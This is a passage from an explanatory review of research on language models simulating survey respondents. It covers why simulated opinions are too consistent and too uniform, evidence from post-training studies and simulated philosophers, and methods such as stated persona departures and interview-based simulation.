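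If a model always gave the typical answer for someone's party, *v* would be 0 and every pair of issues would correlate perfectly. Suchecki and Florès found that simulated answers do lie closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people's answers do. The arithmetic also fits Barrie and Cerina's finding that holding persona traits constant lowers constraint far more among simulated people than among real ones. If two answers have only the persona in common, they are uncorrelated among people with the same persona. Real people's personal parts are related across issues, so some correlation remains.

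The models must also have exaggerated the persona's own effect, because shrinking the personal part isn't enough to explain the results. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the persona explained 0.19 of the variance in real answers and left 0.81 unexplained. With Gemini, the unexplained variance fell to 0.26 on the same scale. If nothing else had changed, the persona would have explained 43% of the variance in Gemini's answers, but it explained 70%. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives 57%, but the actual figure was 73%.

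If a model gives every simulated member of a group that group's most common answer, it can exaggerate some differences between groups and erase others. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy, so that party explains 1% of the variation in their answers. In the simulation, every Democrat says yes and every Republican says no, so party explains all of it. But if 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support the policy, everyone in the simulation says yes, and the real difference between the parties disappears.

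### From many possible answers to one

A language model begins as a base model, which learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This training rewards learning the whole range of answers, not just the typical one. If 60% of the writers who begin a sentence a certain way finish it with "yes", the model does best by giving "yes" a probability of 60%. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, argues that the training objective itself pushes a model towards the average answer for a persona. That would be true if the model had to make one numerical guess instead of assigning probabilities.

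Most of the evidence points instead to post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer 20 survey questions as five personas, 50 times each. For 57% of the combinations of question and persona, all 50 answers were the same. GPT-4o also repeated itself on a task that didn't involve opinions, giving 42 in 78% of its replies when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

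Jang and colleagues then compared base models with their post-trained versions. Each model had to produce answers in stated proportions, such as one option 70% of the time and another 30%. The error was the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. After post-training, it rose from 19% to 34% for Llama, from 20% to 45% for Mistral and from 20% to 54% for Qwen.

The error also grew at each stage of post-training in OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage:

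| Stage of OLMo-2 | Error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 24% |
| After training on example responses | 32% |
| After training on preferred and rejected responses | 41% |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 44% |

Extra training alone doesn't have this effect. A version of Qwen trained on trillions more words and word fragments, but not trained to follow instructions, had an error of 17%. Jang and colleagues also calculated how instruction training had changed the numbers inside two models, then added that change to the base models in steps. The error rose as they added more of the change, and was higher still when they added 125% of it. Since they altered nothing else, this is strong evidence that instruction training causes the narrowing. But the targets in these experiments were letters, numbers and coin flips, so the results don't show directly that instruction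 training makes opinions more closely related.

The narrowing doesn't come from a lack of information about how much people disagree. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's error was 22% when they asked it to estimate the spread of answers in Pew Research Center surveys, but 46% when they had it answer as 100 separate people and pooled the results.

### Wider gaps between groups

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested how post-training affects the way models simulate political groups. Three open models, each in a base and a post-trained version, answered 59 survey questions about the economy in their own words, as members of groups such as Democrats, Republicans or very conservative people. Another model matched the replies to the survey's answer options. In the post-trained versions, the differences between groups were about twice as large as in the real survey.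 In the base versions, they were about 70% as large as in the survey and followed the real pattern of differences more closely.

Concentration alone would produce part of the doubling, as in the 55% and 45% example. The prompts also differed, because the base models continued an interview transcript while the post-trained models were told to play a participant. Still, this result comes closest to what the arithmetic requires, since post-training seems to reduce variation within groups and increase it between them.

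Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that when a post-trained model simulates a Republican, it does so as an assistant character playing one, so the same character plays every simulated person. They acknowledge that a general loss of randomness could also produce their results. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, goes further and attributes much of the reported failure of simulated people to instructing an assistant to play them.

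*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that repeated answers from instruction-trained models varied less than people's answers, but that base models gave many more invalid answers and were less stable. Some of the base models' extra variety is therefore probably noise. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models tend to be more accurate on questions that divide people, and instruction-trained models on questions where most people agree. Post-training would produce this pattern if it concentrated answers regardless of how divided the public is.

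Post-training alone can't cause excess consistency. In Bang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen and Gemma linked opinions too tightly when the persona stated a party and an ideology, and too loosely when the persona was a life story. Any post-training the models had received was the same in both cases.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Ziaei followed one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through post-training and then through further training on survey answers. Each simulated person had a persona of about 60 words based on a real participant in the World Values Survey. The persona covered age, country, religion, trust in others and broad cultural values. Ziaei compared the spread of simulated and real answers to six questions in twelve countries. In the table, 1 means that simulated answers were as spread out as real ones.

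| Version of the model | Exact matches with participants | Spread in five Western countries | Spread in seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Trained on example responses | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Then on preferred responses | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Then by reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preferred-response version, further trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

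The first stage of post-training halved the overall spread, barely improved accuracy, and opened a gap between Western and other countries. Training on survey answers made the model more accurate but reduced the spread again, leaving only 11% of the real spread in Nigeria. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, this version answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated people. Kenyan participants averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

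An experiment with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, shows how a reward can cause this excess consistency. Ziaei tried to restore the spread of answers by rewarding each answer according to how common it was among real people in the same country. The spread instead fell from 0.73 to 0.21, because always giving the most common answer maximizes this reward.

These results are less informative about constraint than they look. In the main comparison, the model always gave its most likely answer, so every difference between simulated people came from their personas. The base model's spread of 1.2 therefore reflected an exaggerated reaction to the persona rather than a realistic range of personal opinion. On average, the base model's answers were also further from the participants' answers than those of the post-trained versions. If everyone gives the same answer to a question, that answer can't correlate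 with anything. Narrowing raises constraint when people with the same persona become more alike, but it can lower constraint when people with different personas become more alike.

### What the persona leaves out

A typical persona mentions only a few attributes, several of them political, such as party and ideology. The model then has to base every answer on the same few facts. But Suchecki and Florès's personas had 31 attributes and the answers were still too closely related, so short personas can't be the whole explanation.

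Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models profiles with information that personas rarely include. The profiles came from three surveys about false claims: one on health and one on climate change in the United States, and one on pandemic politics in South Korea. They described participants' attitudes, habits, demographics and the people they talked to, sometimes with each friend's age, education and politics. The models judged whether each claim was accurate and, in a separate request, whether the person would share it.

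| | Health | Climate | Korean politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between believing and sharing: people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between believing and sharing: simulated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief that the profile explains: people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variation in belief that the profile explains: simulated | 83% | 76% | 74% |
| Variation in sharing that the profile explains: people | 19% | 21% | 4% |
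| Variation in sharing that the profile explains: simulated | 86% | 75% | 58% |

Real people sometimes share a claim because it is funny or signals which side they are on. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. The simulated people rarely distinguished between believing a claim and sharing it.

The table probably overstates the gap for any single model. For each person, Choi and colleagues averaged 13 sets of simulated answers from different models and prompt styles before calculating these figures. Averaging removes noise that the human answers still contain. If the 13 sets correlated at 0.6 with each other, and their disagreements about belief were unrelated to their disagreements about sharing, averaging would inflate the correlation between belief and sharing by more than half.

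The finding about which information mattered is harder to attribute to averaging. Attitudes and social networks both helped predict what real people believed and shared, but for simulated people, attitudes and habits dominated, and leaving the network out of the prediction made little or no difference. Moving the network description from the start of the profile to the end didn't change this. If friends pull some of a person's opinions away from what the person's general attitudes suggest, then a model that makes little or no use of the network description in its prompt removes a source of personal variation.

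### Answering everything at once

A model that answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation can make later answers fit earlier ones. But excess consistency also appears when the model can't see its earlier answers. Suchecki and Florès put every question in a separate request, and Choi and colleagues did the same with believing and sharing. Both studies found connections that were too strong.

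Asking each question in a separate request should weaken the connections between a simulated person's opinions. The randomness in one answer is unrelated to the randomness in the next, whereas a real person brings the same temperament and history to both. Asking all the questions in one conversation could restore some of these realistic connections, or it could make the model treat its first answer as another fact about the persona and rely on it too much.

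Bang and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol in only one format, so their result for that model can't show which of these happens. A fair test would give the same model the same personas and questions in both formats. Chidichimo and colleagues' benchmark makes this kind of comparison possible because it includes a condition that feeds a simulated person's earlier answers back to the model.

### The text that models learn from

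Another proposed cause is the training data. People who follow politics closely have more connected opinions, and they probably write far more about politics. Much of the remaining text may come from outsiders describing what Republicans or feminists supposedly think. A model trained on both kinds of text would have few examples of people who hold mixed views and have little interest in explaining them.

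Kang draws a related distinction between answering as a member of a group would and imitating outsiders' stereotypes of that group. Kang reports that longer, more coherent life stories helped base models reproduce how real partisans see each other, including their exaggerated ideas of what the other side thinks of them. Shor and colleagues cite research in which models exaggerated how politically alike friends are, and suggest that online discussion of polarization may be the cause.

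Choi and colleagues looked for traces of this process. They collected about 42,600 explanations that models wrote for their answers, and had three of the same models identify which facts about the person each explanation used. Political leaning and trust in science came up most often, and social networks relatively rarely. They also searched the open training data of the OLMo models for passages that mentioned both misinformation and one of the profile's attributes. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy appeared often in the 187 passages they found. The passages usually linked an attribute to belief in a specific direction, such as less trust with more belief in false claims.

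This is weak evidence of a cause, and Choi and colleagues call it exploratory. The search covered the training data of one model family, but the simulated answers came from several companies' models. A model's written explanation also may not reflect how it reached its answer. The passages show that the associations were available to learn, but not that the models would have answered differently without them.

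Grief-Albert and colleagues' results for base models, which learn from text but aren't turned into assistants, count against a simple version of this explanation. If exaggerated descriptions of partisans were enough, these models should have exaggerated the differences between groups, but they made groups too similar. The text could still supply associations that post-training makes a model apply more strongly. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on writing by politically engaged and unengaged people, giving them the same post-training, and comparing the correlations between their simulated opinions.

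### Do larger models do better?

Larger models don't seem to make simulated people more realistic in this respect. Chen and colleagues found that the most capable models they tested exaggerated the influence of demographics at least as much as a small Llama model did. In Ziaei's comparison, GPT-4o kept 58% of the real spread of answers and Claude Opus 4 kept 60%, while the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B kept 73% but was less accurate. Shor and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at predicting individuals' opinions, but accuracy didn't rise steadily enough with size for them to forecast further improvement.

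More reasoning hasn't helped much either. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found similar accuracy and diversity whether a model answered directly or reasoned step by step. Suchecki and Florès cite a Pew Research Center test in which match rates were similar at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

A model's ability to describe a public does improve with size. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked post-trained models to estimate the distribution of answers directly, the error fell from 29% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo to 19% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and to 14% for Claude Opus 4.6. But when the two OLMo models answered as individual people, the larger one did worse, with an error of 43% compared with 37%. Companies don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers can't check whether post-training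 has the same effect on them.

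## Are simulated philosophers too consistent as well?

Philosophers are a hard test of whether simulated people are too consistent. They are trained to notice when two of their commitments conflict and to revise one, so a model has less room to overstate their consistency. They are also natural people to consult about values, and a simulated panel would be cheap to assemble.

The most detailed comparison so far found that simulated philosophers disagree with each other too little, and that some of their positions are too closely tied to their specialisms. Its evidence that their opinions are too consistent with one another is weaker.

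### How consistent are real philosophers?

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) reported the views of 1,785 academic philosophers on up to 100 questions, such as whether God exists and whether eating meat is permissible. About half of them answered all 100. Respondents could accept a position, lean towards it, lean against it, reject it or stay neutral.

Some positions were strongly connected:

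| Positions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| God exists / a designer explains why the universe suits life | 0.72 |
| God exists / early abortion is permissible | −0.65 |
| The mind is physical / naturalism is the right approach to philosophy | 0.62 |
| There are moral facts / moral judgments express beliefs | 0.60 |
| God exists / the mind is physical | −0.52 |

Logic explains part of this. Thinking that a designer set up the universe is close to believing in God. But God's existence does not by itself settle whether abortion is permissible, and views on those two questions are correlated nearly as strongly.

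These are among the strongest of thousands of correlations, and most positions are much more weakly correlated. Whether a philosopher believes in God explains only 3.5% of the variation in the other answers, and no other single position explains more. Ten positions, chosen to explain as much as possible together, explain 11.9%. The first principal component, which roughly separates realists and rationalists from their opponents, accounts for 12.3% of the variance. A component of that size would result if every pair of the 101 variables in the analysis had a correlation of about 0.11. Five more components account for at least 2% each, bringing the total to 36%.

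Philosophers do sometimes adjust one answer to fit another. The survey asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Among philosophers who refused to push, 84% would divert the trolley if they saw the diversion question first, but only 67% if they had just refused to push. Bourget and Chalmers checked every other pair of questions for similar effects and found almost none.

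### Too little disagreement

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers from PhilPeople, an online directory, along with their answers to the same 100 questions. Each persona included a philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, but none of their views. Seven models then answered each question separately as each persona: GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four small open models, including a version of Llama further trained on philosophers' answers.

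Shi and Haupt scored answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), in steps of 0.25. The average variance per question was 0.062 among real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 among simulated ones, so the real variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as large. The corresponding standard deviations are about one step for real philosophers and about two-thirds to four-fifths of a step for simulated ones. On their project page, Shi and Haupt give somewhat different variances, with the real variance 1.8 to 3.6 times as large.

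On some questions, a model gave every simulated philosopher the same answer. Llama did this on whether a clay statue and the lump of clay it is made from are one thing or two, although 30% of philosophers in the full survey said one and 42% said two. Claude did it on how much philosophical knowledge there is, where 56% of real philosophers said "a lot" and 33% said "a little".

Such uniformity can coexist with accurate averages. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), simulated philosophers of science differed from real ones by about 9% in average agreement with 30 statements, and the difference was similar for simulated physicists. Various models also often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers when given the survey without personas, as the philosopher David Freeborn describes in Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*

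### Specialists who fit their label

Shi and Haupt also measured how well a philosopher's specialism predicts their positions. They described three kinds of effect:

- **Matching:** the link exists among real philosophers and the model reproduces it. In the full survey, 78% of philosophers of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of everyone else. GPT-5.1 also made its philosophers of religion theists.
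- **Amplified:** the link is real but the models exaggerate it. Specialists in ancient philosophy tend to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. Shi and Haupt give the gap between them and other philosophers as 26 percentage points in the full survey and 69 among simulated philosophers.
- **Spurious:** the link appears only in the simulation. On the "biological view" of personal identity, a person is a living organism and survives as long as the organism does. In GPT-5.1's answers, specialising in philosophy of biology correlated with this view at 0.93, but Shi and Haupt found no significant link among real philosophers.

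The correlation between specialising in philosophy of religion and accepting theism is 0.40 among real philosophers, but it was 0.88 among GPT-5.1's simulated ones. A correlation of 0.88 requires theists and philosophers of religion to be nearly the same people. In Bourget and Chalmers's tables, only 141 respondents specialised in philosophy of religion, so most of the 335 theists must have worked on something else. GPT-5.1 got the direction of the correlation right but left out most of these theists, which makes this a case of amplification.

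The 26-point figure for ancient philosophy seems to be a correlation of 0.26 misread as a percentage. Only about one respondent in 18 specialised in the field, and with so few specialists, a correlation of 0.26 implies a gap of roughly 50 points. The models' 69-point gap would then be a fairly mild exaggeration.

Bourget and Chalmers's results support the biology example. Their list of the strongest links between specialisms and positions includes correlations as low as 0.13, and the link in that example isn't on it.

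Shi and Haupt's most striking comparison also needs correcting. The strongest correlation between a specialism and a position is about twice as high in GPT-5.1 as in the full survey, not 3.2 times as high. They compare GPT-5.1's 0.93 with 0.29, which they give as the survey's highest figure. That is the correlation between metaphysics and "heavyweight realism", roughly the view that questions about what exists have substantive answers. But the same list shows a correlation of 0.48 between philosophy of religion and the belief that a designer explains the universe's suitability for life.

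### What the missing answers hide

The real philosophers in Shi and Haupt's sample answered only 19% of the questions on average. Each question had about 53 human answers on average, enough for a rough estimate of how much philosophers disagree on it. But people with firm views may be more willing to answer, which would exaggerate the disagreement.

It is a much bigger problem for correlations, which need people who answered both questions. If philosophers chose their questions independently, only about 10 of the 277 (277 × 0.19²) answered both questions in a typical pair. Among ten people, two unrelated opinions will show a correlation of about 0.27 in either direction by chance. The overlap is larger if the same people answered most of the questions, but it can't average much more than 53 people.

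Fuller data undermine the main evidence that simulated philosophers' opinions are too closely connected. Shi and Haupt found that the top six components explained 22.4% of the variance among real philosophers and 28% to 34% among simulated ones. In Bourget and Chalmers's much fuller data on real philosophers, the top six explained 36%, more than in any of the models. That figure is probably too high, because Bourget and Chalmers filled in missing answers statistically, which tends to strengthen correlations. The two analyses also selected different answer options. The correct human figure may be above or below the models', so we can't tell from the components whether the simulated philosophers are too consistent.

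The average correlation between specialism and position is no more helpful, because chance alone could account for the human figure. It was 0.099 among real philosophers, and unrelated traits would show an average of about 0.11 in groups of 53 people. The models' averages were 0.077 to 0.091, so on average they didn't exaggerate the link.

Shi and Haupt had fewer than five real specialists to compare with in both the biology and ancient philosophy examples, and they acknowledge that their statistical test isn't valid for groups that small. The lack of a link in their sample is therefore only weak evidence that no link exists. The case for calling the biology effect spurious depends on the full survey.

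The models also ran at temperature 0, so they always gave their most likely answer. Random draws would have increased the variance and weakened the links to specialism, so the setting partly explains both gaps. Both would probably have remained with random draws, because Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often repeats itself even then.

Despite these problems, the evidence still shows that simulated philosophers disagree too little, although the exact ratio depends on the temperature and on who chose to answer. Some models also link particular positions to particular specialisms far more strongly than real philosophers do. Newer models may still produce too little disagreement. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the general public rather than philosophers and found that it still understated the variance of opinion and distorted how opinions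 relate to one another.

### Connections in the wrong places

A simulation can also connect the wrong opinions. Shi and Haupt checked whether the question pairs most strongly correlated among real philosophers were also the most strongly correlated in each model. A perfect match would score 1. Claude scored highest, at 0.16, and the other models scored between 0.04 and 0.09.

Those scores understate how well the models did, because the human correlations are noisy. If real correlations are typically about 0.15 in size and ten people answered each pair, a perfect copy of the true correlations would score only about 0.4, though the models still scored well below that.

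Shi and Haupt argue that models group questions by surface topic, while real philosophers' disagreements cut across topics. In GPT-4o's answers, for example, questions about mind and consciousness dominated the first component, whereas the first component of the human answers mixed logic, metaphysics and philosophy of mind. But the human sample was small, and its first component doesn't resemble that of the full survey, where moral realism is prominent. The small sample's component may be mostly noise, so it isn't a good standard for judging the models.

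The links between specialisms and positions are better evidence, because many of the strongest ones pair a specialism with a position that has a similar name. Specialising in logic correlated with logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, at 0.89 in GPT-5.1, 0.82 in Claude and 0.72 in GPT-4o. Bourget and Chalmers list no such link for logicians, and philosophers of mathematics lean slightly against logicism (−0.19). In GPT-4o, specialising in metaphysics also correlated with the "metaphysical" theory of vagueness at 0.69. Real specialists may well know the best objections to the view that shares their subject's name.

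This resembles the result for the simulated Europeans, whose answers followed whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. The philosophers' personas included no party or values, so the closest attribute was often a specialism.

A simulator has to learn which connections are real as well as how strong they are. Making every correlation weaker wouldn't fix a simulation like this, because the link between theism and opposition to abortion should stay strong, while the link between philosophy of biology and the biological view should be close to zero.

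### Training on real philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B the real connections using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They paired each of 3,434 answers from 226 real philosophers with its opposite and marked the philosopher's answer as preferred. If a philosopher accepted physicalism, for example, the model learned to favour "accept" over "reject" for that persona.

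| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the human spread of correlations (0 is a perfect match) | 0.155 | 0.062 |
| Match between the model's and humans' correlated pairs (1 is perfect) | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| Diversity of answers (entropy) | 0.662 | 0.605 |
| Average variance per question | 0.042 | 0.028 |

The spread of correlations, meaning how many are strong, weak or negative, moved 60% closer to the human spread. But the model barely improved at connecting the right pairs, and its simulated philosophers disagreed even less than before. All of the simulated philosophers gave the same answer on 15 of the 100 questions.

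The improvement is hard to interpret. Much of the human spread comes from chance correlations in tiny groups, so a model could match it better without learning anything about philosophy. And if some of the 226 philosophers were also among the 277 in the test, the model may have been repeating answers from its training data.

Diversity fell overall, but not on every question. Answers about functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, became much more varied, while the simulated philosophers all came to agree about the identity theory, which equates mental states with brain states. Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have overfitted, that 3,434 answers may have been too few, or that the method may favour a single "correct" position over a range of them. They ran only one version of the training, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

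## Can simulated people be given realistic inconsistency?

A researcher might want a simulated public whose opinions are as loosely connected as real people's, or a copy of one real person with that person's own mixture of views. A simulator can achieve the first without the second. Suppose 15% of Democrats oppose legal abortion, and a simulator gives that view to a random 15% of its Democrats. The simulated public then has the right number of dissenters, but the persona based on Ruth, a real Democrat who opposes legal abortion, has an 85% chance of supporting it. That mismatch is a problem for anyone who wants the persona to speak for Ruth, though a pollster may not care.

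### Making people less predictable

The simplest remedy is to raise the model's temperature, which evens out the probabilities it gives to the answer options. An 80–20 split between two options at a temperature of 1 becomes 67–33 at a temperature of 2. Another remedy is to tell the model that real people hold mixed views and that it should answer as this individual, not as a typical member of a group. A third is to replace or supplement the list of attributes with a life story.

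Bang and colleagues tried all of these on their study of newspaper opinion pieces. They matched the totals within each party to the human totals and, for each kind of persona, used whichever temperature or sharpening scored best on a separate half of the data. In the table, 1 is the human level.

| Persona | Qwen: correlation between areas | Qwen: repeatability | Gemma: correlation between areas | Gemma: repeatability |
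|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics, party and ideology | 1.21 | 0.52 | 2.03 | 0.98 |
| The same, higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.92 | 0.90 |
| The same, told to hold mixed views | 1.06 | 0.44 | 1.72 | 0.90 |
| First-person backstory from the same facts | 0.86 | 0.33 | 1.68 | 0.85 |
| Generated life story added | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.95 | 0.98 |
| Life story only, matched afterwards (Anthology) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

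On Qwen, several of these look like successes until one reads the repeatability column. On Gemma, most of them barely work at all.

The instruction alone, without any adjustment of totals or temperature, lowered correlations between policy areas by at most about 15%. It also made simulated people of the same party more alike on every model and survey. With GPT-6.1 Sol, within-party variation fell from 41% of the human level to 33%. A likely reason is that every persona received the same sentence, which didn't specify who should be unusual about what, so they all moved in the same direction.

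Giving simulated people life stories can make them less consistent than real people. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) had a model base the stories on posts by real users of the social network Bluesky instead of inventing them. Of these stories, 18% contradicted themselves, compared with 63% of Anthology's. But when language models used them to answer two Pew Research Center surveys, the correlations between answers were only slightly closer to the human ones than Anthology's, and both were several times further off than one human sample is from another. Cronbach's alpha, which rises as answers to a set of questions agree more closely, was 0.39 in both surveys, compared with 0.78 and 0.83 among real respondents. *SYNTHIA* also matched stories to survey respondents by demographics alone, so even a story that captured a Bluesky user perfectly would be used to represent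 a different person.

### The trouble with randomness

Noise weakens correlations, so the weaker ones in the table don't prove that the simulated people have become more realistic. Bang and colleagues checked by asking each persona every question twice. On Qwen, the remedies left repeatability at 33% to 59% of the human level. Between 14.9% and 18.1% of answers crossed the midpoint of the scale the second time, compared with 8.1% among real people asked ten days apart. A study of opinion change using these personas would find about twice as much change as there really is.

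The looseness also disappears when the answers become less random, because the randomness was hiding how few kinds of simulated person there were. Bang and colleagues reduced the randomness in four of the persona types until they answered about as consistently as people, then measured how far the correlations between their answers were from the human ones. The error rose from between 1.46 and 1.65 to between 2.24 and 2.54, compared with a difference of 1.10 between two samples of real people.

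One could save each randomly drawn answer and reuse it. That would keep the answer the same when a question is repeated word for word, but a reworded question or a new question about the same policy would need a new draw.

Kumagae and Kaneko varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 and found that their coverage score, which measures how far real people are from the nearest simulated one, changed by at most 0.033 for any model. But higher temperatures produced more simulated people who resembled no real person.

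Another approach changes which personas are included rather than how they answer. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) started with over 160,000 personas written from real people's blogs and social media posts, and had a model take a personality questionnaire as each one. They kept the 70% whose answers were most underrepresented relative to a million human responses, then favoured those closest to real people's sets of answers. This method needs each person's full answers to the questionnaire. Bang and colleagues tested a simpler version that reweights personas using only the totals for each question, and it barely changed the correlations between policy areas (1.23 on Qwen, against 1.21 without it). Totals don't show which combinations of views are missing, and reweighting can't add combinations that no persona in the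 pool holds.

### Writing stable departures into the persona

Bang and colleagues concluded that simulated people need to differ from each other in ways that last. Their method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, starts from the usual demographics, party and ideology and then works as follows:

1. Each persona receives a level of political engagement: high for 25% of people, middling for 35% and low for 40%. The sentence for low engagement describes someone who rarely follows politics and forms opinions issue by issue.
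2. It receives a random rating for each of six values, such as tradition, security and fairness. The ratings run from "not very" to "very" important and ignore party.
3. For each policy area, it receives a position relative to people with the same general politics. The position is either about the same as theirs, or somewhat or noticeably more liberal or conservative.
4. The model answers each question from this persona, and the researcher sharpens the probabilities, so that a 60–40 split between two options becomes roughly 94–6.
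5. The researcher shifts the answers so that the totals among Democrats, independents and Republicans match those of a separate human sample. The shift preserves order: a persona more favourable to a policy than another one never ends up less favourable.

The third step follows Converse's observation that people who pay less attention to politics have less constrained opinions. For each policy area, the researcher draws a number *z* from a standard bell curve. The persona is "about the same" as its political peers if *z* is within 0.4*k* of zero and "noticeably" different if *z* is more than 1.2*k* from zero. The value of *k* depends on the persona's engagement. A persona of middling engagement (*k* = 1.6) is about the same as its peers on 48% of policy areas and noticeably different on about 5%. For a disengaged persona (*k* = 0.6), the figures are 19% and about 47%. Highly engaged personas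 are not made to differ from their peers.

In one example, a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics is noticeably more conservative than his peers on taxes, somewhat more conservative on climate and veterans' care, and noticeably more liberal on banks and infrastructure.

These disengaged people do have opinions, though odd ones, which puts the method closer to Achen's view than to that of Converse, who thought many such people had none. Bang and colleagues found some support for this in their ten-day panel, where independents' answers were slightly more repeatable than strong partisans' (0.75 against 0.65). But party loyalty is a rough stand-in for political engagement, which none of their surveys measured.

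The table shows the error in the correlations with every method at 90% of human repeatability.

| Survey and model | Two human samples | New method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion-piece study, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Opinion-piece study, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Spending experiment, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
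| Spending experiment, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method had the lowest error in all six cases, though the last result is less certain because it held in only 76% of random half-samples. If the human figure is the lowest error achievable, the method removed between about a fifth and two-thirds of the best alternative's error above that level. At the settings Bang and colleagues chose for general use, correlations between policy areas were 0.91 to 1.30 times the human level, so their average strength was about right. The remaining error must come largely from linking the wrong opinions, or linking the right ones too strongly or too weakly.

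Most of the benefit came from the stated departures. Without them, the error in the opinion-piece study rose from 1.68 to 1.85 on Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 on Gemma. Replacing all the added traits with irrelevant ones, such as hobbies, raised it further, to 2.10 and 2.51, so longer personas alone don't help. The value ratings lowered the error on Qwen and raised it on Gemma.

To separate the language model's contribution from that of the statistics, Bang and colleagues left the departures out of the persona and applied them directly to the answer probabilities. This worked nearly as well as the full method on Qwen (an error of 1.74, against 1.65) but hardly helped on Gemma (2.46, against 1.70), so Gemma needed the departures described in the persona to turn them into coherent answers.

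### Where the method falls short

The results with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol were weaker. When Bang and colleagues matched only the overall totals, the method's error was 2.47, well below the best simpler persona's 3.91. When they matched totals within each party, its error was 2.22, above the best simpler persona's 1.91. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each departure to every question in its policy area, which made opinions within an area 2.05 times as correlated as real ones. The model seems to have relied too heavily on the departures, just as models tend to rely too heavily on whichever attribute is closest to the question.

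Departures from the party line that are stated for some policy areas also don't carry over to others. When Bang and colleagues stated them for only three of five areas, Qwen's correlations involving the other two stayed at 1.53 times the human level, about the same as with no departures (1.55). A researcher therefore has to know in advance which subjects will come up. Gemma's personas were also too stable, with 0.4% of answers changing sides when the questions were asked again. All three surveys were American, so it isn't known whether the method would work in a country with several parties.

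The method can't copy individuals, as Bang and colleagues say. They redrew the random traits from scratch, six times in all, and the error on Qwen stayed between 1.60 and 1.76. Each redraw gave each respondent's persona a different set of odd views, but the simulated public was about equally realistic every time. The persona standing for Ruth might dissent on abortion in one draw and on bank regulation in the next, because its departures are drawn at random and not from Ruth's own views.

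### Starting from one real opinion

To copy a person, a simulator needs information that demographics don't reveal. Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, tried adding a single opinion. They used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 controversial statements from "certainly false" to "certainly true". A factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together, sorted them into nine clusters, including one on the supernatural and one on partisan issues such as gun control. The researchers gave a model each respondent's demographics and rating of the most typical statement in a cluster, then had it predict the rest.

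With GPT-3.5, adding a known opinion from the same cluster as the question reduced the average error on the six-point scale from 1.70 with demographics alone to 1.34. An opinion from another cluster barely helped (1.67). The same-cluster opinion halved the error for supernatural beliefs, from 2.58 to 1.26, but only reduced it from 1.41 to 1.34 for partisan issues, probably because the demographics already included political leaning. Three other models showed the same broad pattern.

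Giving a model one of a person's real opinions helps it guess their related opinions. But a belief network records which views usually go together, and people with unusual combinations of views are the hardest to copy. If a model following the network is told that Ruth opposes abortion, it might make her conservative on sexual morality too. Chuang and colleagues measured the error in each answer, not the correlations between answers, so their results don't show whether adding a real opinion made the simulated people more alike or less alike.

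### Interviewing the person

A more thorough approach is to interview people at length. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice agent interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on everything from childhood to views on current issues. The participants also took surveys, and repeated them two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 150 General Social Survey questions in the role of each participant. Park and colleagues removed the question being predicted from the model's input, along with test questions that duplicated something in the interview.

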